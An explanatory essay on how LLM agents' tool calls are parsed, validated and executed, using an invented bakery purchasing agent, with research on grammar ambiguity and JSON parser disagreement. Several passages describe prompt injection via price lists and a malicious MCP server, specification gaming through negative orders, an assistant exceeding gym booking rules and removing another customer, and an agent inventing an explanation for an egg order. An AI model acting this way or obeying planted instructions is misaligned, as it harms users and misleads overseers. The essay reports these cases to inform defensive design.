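# Ambiguous Commands and Excessive Quantities in the Typed Action Interfaces of Language-Model Agents

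## How a model's text becomes an action

A language model produces text, and a language-model agent is a system in which other software acts on that text, for example by searching the web, sending email, moving money or ordering goods. Most agents do this through a typed action interface, which is a fixed set of actions that the agent may request. Each action has named arguments of declared types, such as a number, a piece of text or one choice from a list. Developers call the actions tools and a request for one a tool call. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model chooses when and how to call them, but it "never runs anything on its own."

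Typed fields let a program read a model's request without interpreting prose. Without them, the model could write a sentence asking for fifty kilos of bread flour from the mill, and a program could search the sentence for a number and a product. The search would fail if the model phrased the request in a way the program didn't recognize. Anthropic advises that if a developer is writing a pattern-matching rule to extract a decision from prose, that decision should have been a tool call. Fixed fields also make it easy for other programs to check a request before anything happens, for example by comparing the amount with a limit.

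Each model provider has its own format for tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives tools and models from different makers a common format. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

### An order for flour

Take a bakery that gives an agent the job of buying ingredients. The agent has one action, buy(item, quantity, unit, supplier). The bakery's developer declares it in a schema, a machine-readable statement of which arguments an action takes and which values they may have. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, and in the layout that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes, the declaration looks like this:

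```json
{
  "name": "buy",
  "description": "Order an ingredient for the bakery.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the ingredient"
      },
      "quantity": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount, counted in the unit given"
      },
      "unit": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["g", "kg", "litre", "piece"]
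      },
      "supplier": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the supplier"
      }
    },
    "required": ["item", "quantity", "unit", "supplier"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

All four arguments are compulsory, a fifth is forbidden, and the unit must come from a list of four. A correct call is much shorter:

```json
{
  "name": "buy",
  "arguments": {
    "item": "bread flour",
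    "quantity": 50,
    "unit": "kg",
    "supplier": "Northgate Mill"
  }
}
```

The bakery is invented, but real businesses already run this way. In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread and bakery orders, according to The Star's *The barista is human* (2026).

### From text to delivery

The model writes the call one token (a short chunk of text) at a time, as it writes everything else. It works from the schema and the results of earlier calls, without having seen the code behind the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, explains that the schema reaches the model as text among its instructions. The descriptions in the schema therefore matter a good deal. If the description of "quantity" didn't say whether the number was in kilograms or sacks, the model would have to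 guess.

At this point the order is only a string of characters, and the 50 in it is a 5 followed by a 0. A parser, a program that turns a command's text into a structure other programs can use, builds a record with four fields, one of which holds the number fifty. In OpenAI's interface the application must parse twice, because the arguments arrive as JSON-encoded text inside a response that is itself JSON. The NSA traces a request from the model to a client library, which rewrites it as a protocol message, then to a server and then to the tool. Each of these components may parse the text again, and two of them may interpret the same text as different commands, which is called parser disagreement.

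A validator then checks the record against the schema, confirming that there is a field called "quantity", that it holds a number, and that "kg" is an allowed unit. A call for two "sacks" fails because "sack" is not among the four units. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the model receives the failure as an error message so that it can try again. In an example from the MCP documentation, a flight-booking tool rejects a departure date and returns the current date, and the model then calls again with a future date. Retrying is convenient but a little dangerous, because a model that has just had "sack" rejected may send the same 2 with "kg". The validator tests only whether the call conforms to the schema, so it accepts the second call, and the bakery gets two kilos of flour instead of two sacks.

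The checker then decides whether the parsed command may run. The checker can be a person. MCP recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. The checker can also be software. *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes rules at the gateway that calls pass through, such as a rule that a financial amount must stay below an approved threshold.

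Finally, the executor carries out the command by sending the order to the mill, and the bakery now owes money. The result returns to the model as more text. The model may then write another call, and the loop continues until the model responds without one. One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI tells developers to assume that it will.

Not every system has all of these parts. The sample program in OpenAI's guide checks the function's name, parses the arguments and passes them straight to the code that acts. This is harmless in the sample because the function only returns a horoscope. A developer who copied the pattern for a `buy` function would have an executor with no checker in front of it.

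### Meaning, amount and permission

A command can be ambiguous, specify an excessive quantity, or call for an action the agent isn't permitted to take. Any one of these problems can occur without the other two.

Suppose an agent orders 20 kg of "organic rye and seed mix" from a supplier the owner has approved. The baker wants both the rye and the seeds to be organic, because the mix is for a loaf the bakery sells as organic. The supplier's software applies "organic" only to the rye and ships it with ordinary seeds. The weight is correct and the agent was authorized to place the order, but the item description can be read two ways.

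A model may work out that a bakery needs 50,000 grams of bread flour, then enter 50000 in the quantity field and "kg" in the unit field. The agent's job is to buy flour and it has chosen the right mill, but its command unambiguously requests fifty tonnes.

The agent might also order one deck oven. The command is clear and the quantity is small, but the owner authorised only ingredients, and an oven costs more than a year's flour. The schema accepts the order because its "item" field allows any text. Similarly, a supplier's name in the call does not prove that the agent may buy from that supplier. The Model Context Protocol applies the same principle to identifiers that tools return, such as a shopping basket number. On a server that can identify its callers, such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. A capability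 here is an unforgeable permission to perform named operations on a named object.

The NSA's guidance makes nearly the same distinctions. It recommends validating every tool call against "well-defined schemas, expected ranges, and the intended context". The categories don't match exactly, because a schema can establish that "item" holds text but not what the text means, and context covers more than permission. But a developer who checks only the schema has not addressed the problems with the fifty tonnes and the oven.

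### Where bad commands come from

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, relays a list of seven tool-use errors: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. Together, a parser and a validator should stop invented functions, bad formatting, and wrong argument names and types. They usually let through repeated calls and wrong values of the right type, and they have nothing to inspect when the model fails to make a call.

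The review also reports that when a user's request lacks a required argument, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking. The bakery's schema requires all four arguments. A baker who types "we're low on eggs" names an item but no quantity, so the model will make up the number unless it asks. The experiment behind that finding used older models, and the review reports that newer ones have made real progress in choosing the right tool for a single request, but errors still occur. In November 2026, Landymore's *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026) reported on an investor who received 72 eggs from a shopping agent. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart. When asked why, it could find no note explaining the four. It then suggested that it had misread the eggs line on a photographed shopping list, but the list had no eggs line. The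 investor had checked out the cart himself, so the order did have a human checker. At the Stockholm café, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The Star also reports orders of 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

Sometimes the model does exactly what someone asked, and the problem is the request itself. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a scenario in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every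 machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The request may also come from someone who never speaks to the agent. Agents read web pages, emails and the output of other tools, and an attacker can plant instructions there for the model to follow. Security writers call this prompt injection. The bakery could be attacked through a line in a supplier's price list telling purchasing agents to triple their orders. The model receives both the baker's wishes and the price list as text, and may not distinguish between them. A tool's description can also contain planted instructions. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious tool server to an agent that already had access to a user's WhatsApp account. The server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's messages. The server had shown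 a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

Some agents pursuing a goal or a score discover that the interface accepts something its designers never considered. Suppose the bakery's owner rates the agent on how little it spends. The schema accepts any number, so an order for minus 50 kg of flour is valid, and if the accounts book it as a refund, spending falls. Researchers call this specification gaming. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about a mild real case, in which an AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. Its goal was a user's booking rather than a numerical score, but it too used a method that the system accepted and the user had not approved.

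### Why the executor cannot judge

An order for 5,000 eggs could reach the bakery's executor for several reasons. The model may have added a zero. An apprentice may have asked for the eggs as a joke, or the egg farm's newsletter may have contained a planted instruction. The owner may score the agent on how rarely the bakery runs out of anything, and the agent may have learned that larger orders never lower its score. Or the bakery may need the eggs for a very large wedding on Saturday. The JSON can be identical in all five cases, so the executor cannot distinguish them from the command alone.

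Records made afterwards may be no more helpful. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances. The attacker then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed those actions.

A check on the command itself works regardless of the reason for the order. If orders above 600 eggs require the owner's approval, the check will stop an excessive order whether it came from an extra zero, a joke, a planted instruction or an attempt to game a score. It will also delay a legitimate large order, such as one for a wedding, until the owner approves it.

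A long-standing rule in software security is to treat input of unknown origin as untrusted and check it before acting on it. For an agent, this rule also covers the model's own output. AWS lists a common mistake in which developers validate user input but not the model's arguments, because they assume a model cannot produce malformed ones. It points out that bad arguments can reach a tool "through ordinary reasoning", without an attacker. AWS recommends several layers of checks. While the model writes, constrained generation blocks every token that would break the schema. A second schema check runs just before the tool does, and the gateway separately enforces business rules such as spending thresholds. The NSA applies the rule to the whole chain, treating each tool's output as untrusted input to whatever comes next.

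MCP's specification of July 2026 states that servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs, but whoever writes the server has to implement that validation. Two months earlier, the NSA noted of the previous version that, according to its own documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The NSA also noted that strict validation was often missing in practice. A bakery that connects its agent to a supplier's server therefore cannot assume, just because both use MCP, that anyone at the supplier's end will question an order for fifty tonnes.

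## Command languages in which one sentence has two meanings

The `buy` action keeps the item, the quantity and the unit in separate fields. Suppose the bakery's developer had instead let the agent write short English orders, such as "buy 20 kg flour and sugar". The mill could reasonably deliver 20 kg of each, 20 kg in total, or 20 kg of flour and an unspecified amount of sugar.

### A grammar for bakery orders

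A program that reads such orders needs a grammar, a set of rules for building valid sentences. The usual kind is a context-free grammar, which textbooks write as G = (V, Σ, R, S). V is a set of names for the parts of a sentence, such as "amount", and Σ is the set of words that can appear in a finished sentence. R is the set of rules, each giving a possible replacement for a name in V, and S is the name from which every sentence starts. The grammar is context-free because a rule for "amount" applies regardless of what is next to "amount".

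A loose grammar for the bakery might look like this, with the arrow meaning "can be" and the bar meaning "or":

```
order  → "buy" each | "buy" total | "buy" lines
each   → amount items
total  → amount items
lines  → line | line "and" line
line   → amount item | item
items  → item "and" item
amount → number unit
number → "5" | "20" | "50"
unit   → "g" | "kg"
item   → "flour" | "sugar" | "salt"
```

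To build a sentence, start with "order" and keep replacing the leftmost name until only words remain. Three different routes end in the same sentence:

```
order ⇒ buy each  ⇒ buy amount items  ⇒ … ⇒ buy 20 kg flour and sugar
order ⇒ buy total ⇒ buy amount items  ⇒ … ⇒ buy 20 kg flour and sugar
order ⇒ buy lines ⇒ buy line and line ⇒ … ⇒ buy 20 kg flour and sugar
```

Each route corresponds to a parse tree, the structure that the parser passes to the rest of the program. Under `each`, the tree splits into an amount and a pair of items, and the rule's code orders that amount of each item, 40 kg altogether. The tree under `total` has the same shape but a different label, and the code orders 20 kg to be shared between the two items. Under `lines`, the tree splits at "and" into "20 kg flour" and "sugar", which has no amount.

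A grammar is ambiguous if at least one sentence has more than one parse tree. *Environment-Sensitive Lexicographic Disambiguation for Contextual Parsing* (2026) gives the example f(0), which can be read as a call to a function f or as two adjacent factors, f and (0). It also defines an ambiguity order k, the largest number of structures that any one part of a sentence can have. The value of k is 2 for f(0) and 3 for the bakery's grammar.

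If the developer had merged `each` and `total` into one rule, the grammar would give only two trees, but the sentence would be no clearer. The code that acts on the tree would have to choose between 20 kg and 40 kg, and a tool that inspects grammars can't find that choice.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

The bakery will also want longer lists, and the obvious rule is list → list "and" list | item. This rule makes any list of three or more items ambiguous. With four items, "flour and sugar and salt and yeast", the top of the parse tree can split at any of the three "and"s. A split after "flour" leaves three items together, which can be grouped in two ways. A split after "sugar" leaves two pairs, which can be grouped in only one way. A split after "salt" again leaves three items together, which can be grouped in two ways, so there are 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 trees. Counting the same way, a list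 of five items has 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14 trees.

The number of trees for a list with n "and"s is the Catalan number Cat(n). Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University give the formula as Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each tree is one way of bracketing the list. The first term counts every sequence of n opening and n closing brackets, and the second removes the sequences that don't nest properly. Three "and"s give 20 − 15 = 5 trees, and a list of ten items, which has nine "and"s, gives 4,862. *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (Church and Patil, 1982), the classic paper on the subject, notes that ordinary English sentences can have hundreds or even thousands of trees.

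All 4,862 trees contain the same ten items, so the mill would send the same goods whichever tree its parser chose. The choice would matter if the developer added "or" on the same pattern, because "flour and sugar or honey" could mean flour with either sugar or honey, or it could mean either flour with sugar or honey alone. The number of trees is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The sentence about 20 kg has only three trees, but each leads to a different delivery.

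*Resolvable Ambiguity* (2019) argues that banning all ambiguity is too strict. It would allow ambiguous sentences as long as the user can always rewrite one to get the intended parse tree, for example by adding brackets. This suits a programmer whose compiler reports the ambiguity, and it could suit a model that receives an error message and can try again. The bakery's grammar would still fail this test. An agent can leave the amount of sugar unspecified by writing "buy sugar and 20 kg flour", which fits only `lines`, but `each` and `total` accept exactly the same sentences, so no rewording can select one over the other.

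### How a parser settles on one reading

*Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication* illustrates ambiguity with the command "List all flights on Tuesday", which can mean "list Tuesday's flights" or "on Tuesday, list all flights". It then raises the question of whether a parser should return every parse tree or any single one. A program that carries out commands usually needs only one. If the parser returns one tree without indicating that there were others, anyone relying on its output will not know that the command was ambiguous.

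Many parsers take the first match. The bakery's parser might try `each`, then `total`, then `lines`, and stop at the first that fits, so the agent gets 40 kg. Moving `total` to the top of the file would halve every such order, even though the rules themselves would be the same. Another common policy is the longest match, which gives each part of the sentence as much text as possible. The amount then applies to "flour and sugar" because that is longer than "flour". This rules out `lines`, but `each` and `total` match the same length of text, so the parser still needs a way to break the tie.

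Programming languages have had this problem for decades. One example is "if flour is low then if the mill is open then buy flour else email the owner". If "else" belongs to the nearer "if", the owner gets an email when flour is low and the mill is closed. If it belongs to the first "if", the owner gets an email whenever flour is not low, but none when flour is low and the mill is closed. Many languages choose the nearer "if". *Model Checking Parse Trees* (2012) describes resolving ambiguity this way, by preferring one parser action to another, as error-prone, and cites a case in Standard ML where either choice is wrong for some inputs.

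Default values also hide a choice. Under `lines` the sugar has no amount, and a parser might fill in 1 kg. Missing fields are common in real tool calls. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, gave six commercial models a tool with an optional field that had a default. Five left the field out in all 40 of their calls, so a program that fills in defaults and one that doesn't ended up with different calls.

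The developer could look for ambiguous sentences with a program that lists the grammar's sentences and counts the trees for each. The grammar above produces 462 sentences, of which 54 have three trees and the rest have one. With the recursive list rule, however, the number of sentences is infinite. A search from the shortest sentence upwards will eventually find an ambiguous one if one exists, but will run forever if none does.

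Detecting ambiguity in context-free grammars is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it for every grammar. The proof uses a puzzle about dominoes, each with one string of letters on the top half and another on the bottom. The goal is to lay a row, reusing dominoes freely, in which the tops spell the same text as the bottoms. Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every set of dominoes, whether a solution exists. Any set of dominoes can be turned into a grammar with two kinds of sentence. One kind spells out the tops of a row and then lists the dominoes' numbers in reverse, and the other does the same with the bottoms. A sentence is of both kinds, and therefore ambiguous, exactly when its row solves the puzzle. A program that could detect ambiguity in every grammar could therefore also tell whether any set of dominoes has a solution.

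*Default Disambiguation for Online Parsers* (2019) adds that even the best heuristics miss some sources of ambiguity. A designer who keeps adding disambiguation rules cannot, in general, know when the list is complete.

### Keeping the input language simple

It is easier to start from a grammar that leaves the parser no choices:

```
order → "buy" "(" line rest
rest  → ";" line rest | ")"
line  → item ":" number unit
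```

The agent would write `buy(flour: 20 kg; sugar: 20 kg)`. After each item, a semicolon means that another item follows, and a closing bracket ends the order. A grammar is deterministic if a parser can read any command in it this way, from left to right with a stack as its memory, and never have more than one possible move. Deterministic grammars are always unambiguous, and parsing takes time proportional to the length of the text. One drawback is that the agent can no longer ask for 20 kg in total and must decide how to split it between flour and sugar. The developer also has to fix a notation for numbers, because a comma marks decimals in some countries and thousands in others.

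Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues made the general case for such restrictions, an approach now called language-theoretic security, in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011). Their rule is to use "a sufficiently strong parser for an input language, but no stronger". They rank languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. Regular languages, which simple search patterns describe, are at the bottom, followed by deterministic context-free languages, then context-free languages in general, and finally languages that take a full computer to recognize. A developer can prove useful properties of parsers for languages near the bottom. Processing an input in a language at the top can amount to running a program, so a hostile input may make the parser run forever or perform computations the attacker chooses.

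The ranking also matters when two organizations write their own parsers for the same language, as the bakery and the mill might. A program can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars accept the same sentences, but no program can do this for context-free grammars in general. The paper wrongly states that every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a parser reading from the left can't identify the middle, so that grammar is not deterministic. A developer who has shown only that a grammar is unambiguous therefore may not be able to check whether it accepts the same sentences as the mill's.

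Sassaman and colleagues go further and blame undecidable problems in the design of protocols for the endless supply of new security holes. This is harder to establish, because undecidability only rules out a single method that works for every grammar. A developer usually has one grammar, which may be easy to analyze. The paper's examples are stronger support, such as hand-written parsers that accepted forged digital signatures because they did not enforce the whole format. Even a perfect grammar covers only structure, so the bakery's `item` field could still hold "flour and sugar".

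### Finding the call in the model's text

Commercial interfaces return tool calls separately from the rest of the model's reply. With an open-weight model, the inference server (the program that runs the model and answers requests) has to find the call in a stream of text, and the call's format depends on the model. NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo server lists JSON between tags for some Nemotron models, XML-style tags for Qwen3-Coder, and a custom grammar with its own string delimiters for Google's Gemma 4. Other models write Python-style calls, such as `buy(item="bread flour", quantity=50)`.

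All of these formats use delimiters, and a delimiter can also occur inside a value. The supplier name Miller's breaks a Python-style call if the model puts it in single quotes and does not escape the apostrophe to mark it as text. In the XML style, a value sits between an opening tag with the parameter's name and a closing tag. The Qwen3 parser in vLLM, a widely used open server, ends a value at the closing tag or, if there is none, where the next parameter opens. If an agent is writing a manual on this format, a tag in the manual's text could end the argument early. Escaping delimiters inside values prevents this if the model does it correctly. Stating the length of each value first would also work in principle, but the model would have to count characters. Sassaman and colleagues also note that length fields make a format at least context-sensitive, which is harder to parse than context-free.

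A collision can also happen at a single token. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a case where the model Qwen3-32B was partway through a file path and its most likely next token was the special marker that opens a new turn in the conversation. In the study's own engine, the marker had a probability of 28%, against 7% for the correct character. The engine emitted the marker, the model ended its turn, and the agent treated the broken call as the final answer. Another server, llama.cpp, constrained the output with a grammar, so the call stayed well-formed but the path lacked a character. That is arguably worse, because the call looks valid but the file name is wrong.

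Some parsers have been much more powerful than their input required. In August 2025, vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder passed arguments of unrecognized type to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Any authenticated user who could get the model to put code in an argument could run that code on the server, according to *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a record in the OSV vulnerability database. The developers fixed this in version 0.10.1.1. AVID (2026), a similar database for AI systems, lists a fault in vLLM's parser for Python-style calls. The parser searched for calls with a nested pattern so complex that crafted text could stall the service. The developers fixed this fault in version 0.9.0.

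A server can also treat a command as conversation. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on vLLM with the documented settings for its model family. The server reported no tool calls in 200 requests, although 166 of the responses contained a call in JSON. The model had left out the wrapping that the parser looks for. Replacing only the parser or only the template, which presents the tools and instructions to the model, recovered no calls. Replacing both recovered 196. The server reported no errors, so a bakery with the mismatched settings would see an agent that never orders flour and might blame the model. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 first responses and found none that the configured parser had wrongly rejected. They conclude that the parser had no bug and that the components followed different specifications.

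Failures like this are fairly common. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) attributes 9.4% of its sampled bug reports to model output that a parser could not read. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way, drawn from four agent projects. In 49 of them, the output did not match the template the parser expected. Of these, 21 crashed the session and 19 produced a wrong result with no warning.

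Chen and colleagues found that developers often respond by making the parser more tolerant. This follows an old principle of internet engineering, that programs should be strict in what they send and lenient in what they accept, and it rescues calls that would otherwise fail. But each added tolerance is another rule that the parser applies without notice. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes a system of agents for physics simulations that tries four methods in turn: it parses the whole reply as JSON, looks inside a marked code block, takes the first stretch of text in curly brackets, and finally repairs incomplete JSON by adding closing brackets. Suppose a purchasing agent with the same rules wrote an order for 50 kg, remarked that the storeroom was nearly full, and then wrote a second order for 20 kg. The parser would take the first bracketed text, and the agent would buy the 50 kg that the model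 had just rejected.

A tolerant system may also fail to reject a call that it could not parse. Wu Long's developer blog post *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem* describes how a model working through two intermediary services sent fragments of malformed calls to OpenClaw, an agent program. The parser could not assemble the fragments, but they still reached the file-writing tool, which used pieces of JSON as the names of new files and directories. Wu Long's rule is that a parser should produce either a valid call or an error.

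### Calls cut off in mid-stream

Servers usually send a model's output piece by piece as the model writes it, and the stream can stop early if the connection drops or the model reaches its length limit. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut a call's arguments at ten different points and passed the fragments to six parsers. One cut fell inside the number 12. Python's standard parser in strict mode and two Go parsers rejected that fragment, and one agent framework passed it on as raw text. The partial parser in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, closed the object and returned a count of 1 instead of 12.

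Numbers are especially vulnerable to truncation because they have no closing mark. A string without its final quotation mark is visibly unfinished, but the first digit of 12 is itself a valid number, and only the comma or bracket after a number shows that it is complete. In the bakery's order for 50 kg of flour, a cut after the 5 would leave an order for 5 kg. The schema would catch this mistake because the unit and the supplier, which come after the quantity, would be missing. It would not catch a cut in the last field, where a repaired call might name the supplier as "Northgate" or just "North". If the developer moved the quantity to the end, the order for 5 kg would also pass.

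Such software commonly repairs cut-off output. The server vllm-mlx, for example, closes the tags itself if the model's output stops partway through one. Handling unfinished calls can also reduce delays for users. According to vLLM's documentation for its GLM-4 parser, waiting for a complete value, such as a file with thousands of characters of code, meant that users saw nothing for several seconds. The parser now sends long strings as they arrive.

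A server that streams a response can't take back text it has already sent. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested the Python-style parser of vLLM 0.32.0 on a call that gave the same argument, a file path, twice. When the parser read the whole response at once, it kept the second path. When streaming, it had already sent the first path by the time the second arrived, and it then sent what it calculated to be the missing remainder. The result was the first path followed by the end of the second, a value that doesn't match any reading of the original text.

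Gateways, which relay requests between applications and several model providers, can mix up whole calls. When a model makes two calls at once, each piece of the stream carries an index that shows which call it belongs to. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in which a gateway corrupts the index, so the application joins the arguments of separate calls into one malformed piece of JSON. The gateway still reports success. If an order for flour and an order for sugar were joined this way, a parser that repairs malformed JSON might turn them into a single order.

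Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend checking streamed arguments only once they are complete. An application can still show a half-written order, as long as the checker and the executor wait for the finished one. The model must also produce the closing bracket itself, because a parser that adds its own can make any fragment look complete.

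## When two programs read the same JSON differently

Even when a call arrives complete, two programs can read the same text as different commands. JSON's grammar doesn't cause this. It consists of six punctuation marks, strings, numbers and the words `true`, `false` and `null`, and the first character of a value always determines its type. The only ambiguity in the published rules is that a space before an opening bracket can belong to either of two rules, which doesn't affect the meaning.

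The differences arise when a program turns JSON names and values into fields it can use. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the current internet standard, defines which texts are valid but leaves part of their meaning to each parser. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) closes some of these gaps by defining a stricter version for programs that need predictable results.

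### What the standards leave open

Suppose the bakery has a small program that corrects the agent's orders for stock already in the storeroom. Instead of editing the quantity, the program adds a second one at the end:

```json
{
  "item": "bread flour",
  "quantity": 50,
  "unit": "kg",
  "supplier": "Northgate Mill",
  "quantity": 20
}
```

This is valid JSON. A parser that keeps the first value for a repeated name produces an order for 50 kg, and one that keeps the last value produces an order for 20 kg. The bakery's schema accepts both orders. A validator normally checks the record after the parser has built it, when only one quantity is left.

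The 2017 standard recommends unique names with the word SHOULD, which is weaker than MUST in internet standards. Bray calls the behavior of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable". Many parsers keep only the last copy, some report an error, and others return every copy. In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, JSON's main designer, Crockford (2013), regretted that the SHOULD could not become a MUST and suggested that any parser that tolerated repeated names should at least have to take the last one. The 2017 standard has no such rule. I-JSON forbids repeated names and lets a receiver reject any message that contains them.

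Neither version specifies how a program matches a name in the text to a field in its own code. The original JSON library for Go, a programming language common in server software, ignores letter case when matching names. If a call contains "Quantity", a Go program using that library stores the number in its "quantity" field. A program that requires an exact match treats the quantity as missing and "Quantity" as an unknown field. Tsai, Martí and colleagues (2025), in *A new experimental Go API for JSON*, call the Go behavior a surprising default and a potential security vulnerability.

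Programs also differ in whether they convert the text "50", in quotation marks, to the number 50 or reject the call. I-JSON makes such conversions more common, because Bray recommends sending very large or very precise numbers as text, which the receiving program must then convert.

Programs can also interpret omitted fields differently. The bakery's developer might make "unit" optional and declare "kg" as its default. According to JSON Schema's *Annotations*, a default does not fill in missing values during validation, though many people would expect it to. The order may therefore leave the validator with no unit. One program might then add "kg" from the schema, while the mill's software might treat a quantity of 50 with no unit as 50 sacks.

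Finally, a call can contain a field that the schema doesn't declare, such as a delivery date. The bakery's schema forbids this with the line `"additionalProperties": false`. A schema without that line accepts the extra field, and one program may drop it while another passes it on. For I-JSON protocols, Bray suggests that receivers ignore names they don't recognize, so that new features don't break old software. This is sensible for a protocol that many organizations upgrade at different times, but a receiver may discard part of a message without notifying the sender.

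In *How a subtle MCP server bug almost cost me $230 a month*, Traub describes this happening to an agent that managed tasks in a project management tool. The agent tried to update some custom fields with a parameter that wasn't in the tool's schema. The server dropped the parameter, updated everything else and reported success. Traub's logs contained 16 such failures across seven tasks, each of which used about 93,000 tokens before the agent found another way. With an error message, the agent would have known at once to try a different tool.

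### The same bytes through 17 programs

In a November 2026 study, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz measured how often the components of an agent system differ in these ways. They gave identical bytes to 17 software configurations, 12 parsers and five schema validators. Each ran inside a thin wrapper that recorded either the resulting call or a rejection. The wrapper wrote every call in a common form, with the names sorted and each value labelled with its type. The program that compared the results therefore didn't have to parse any JSON, a step that could have introduced another interpretation.

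The study counted a disagreement when two components accepted the same input but produced different calls, and a split when only one accepted it. All the inputs were for one small tool that took an action, a file path and a count. Ordinary calls produced no disagreements between any pair of components.

The test of names used 22 inputs, each with a repeated name or one that nearly matched a declared field. Of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, 43 gave different values for the same field on at least one input. This is partly because some parsers return every name and value they find, while others fill in a fixed record with the fields that the tool declares. When a name was in unusual letter case, the parsers that return everything found no matching field. The Go libraries filled the field anyway, and two official MCP SDKs (software development kits, which are libraries for building tools and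 agents) used the field's default value.

The programming language mattered less than these design choices. Two Go libraries disagreed on some names, while the two official SDKs agreed on all 22 inputs. But the SDKs disagreed on 21 of the 22 type inputs that at least one of them accepted. One converted the text "12" to a number and accepted very large integers, and the other rejected both.

The 21 splits come from only two differences between the SDKs, because 20 of the type inputs were integers too large for 64 bits. A split is also usually less serious than a disagreement, since a call that the executor rejects does nothing. The 43 pairs disagreed on inputs designed to provoke disagreement, and the deployed parsers included three settings of Python's standard parser and two versions of one Go library. The count is good evidence that a developer can't assume parsers will agree, but it is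 not an estimate of how often an agent's orders go wrong. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also found three deployed products in which the check and the action treated letter case differently, and reported them privately.

When the checker and the executor parse a call separately, the checker can approve a different call from the one that runs. A human checker can make the same mistake, because the approval screen shows the call as one component parsed it. Showing the raw text instead would help little, since a person can easily overlook a repeated name in a long call.

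### Omitted fields in ordinary calls

The most common disagreements in the study arose when models left out optional fields, as the schema allowed, and required no attacker or strange input. Five of the six commercial models left out optional fields every time, and the sixth left out a different optional field in 31 of 40 calls.

The difference is often harmless, because the tool later falls back on the same value. It matters if the tool's fallback differs from the schema's default, or if the checker's decision depends on the missing field. Suppose the bakery's checker blocks flour orders above 100 kg. If the missing unit defaults to "kg", the checker will approve an order for 50. If the mill then assumes the unit is a 25 kg sack, the bakery will receive 1,250 kg.

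Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools from 106 MCP servers to find out how common the conditions for this are. The servers were the 100 most used in Smithery, a public registry, and six official reference servers. After removing duplicates, they checked each of the remaining 4,693 schemas with two widely used validators, under two versions of the JSON Schema standard, and compared a call that omitted the optional fields with the same call after filling in the defaults.

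The components produced different arguments or verdicts for 558 of the schemas, or 11.9%. In 17 cases, the validators differed on whether the schema itself was valid. The two versions of the standard interpret some keywords differently, and almost none of the tools specified which version they were written for. In the other 541 cases, the arguments depended on whether a component filled in defaults. This difference could lead to a wrong action, but the survey didn't run the servers, so it can't show how many would have acted differently.

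All 5,778 schemas, as the registry served them, also accepted undeclared top-level fields. The bakery's `buy` schema has one line forbidding them, so it would have been the only exception had it been in the registry.

### JSON text inside a string

Some tools take an argument that is itself a piece of JSON, written as a string. The mill might offer an action with a single argument called "order":

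```json
{
  "order": "{\"item\": \"bread flour\", \"quantity\": 50}"
}
```

The backslashes mark the inner quotation marks as part of the text, so a parser that reads this call returns one field holding a string. The 50 is still text, and the call has no "quantity" field for the bakery's checker to compare with a limit. The mill's server parses the string later, after the check. It may use a different library, so the two programs may again disagree about repeated names, letter case, types and defaults.

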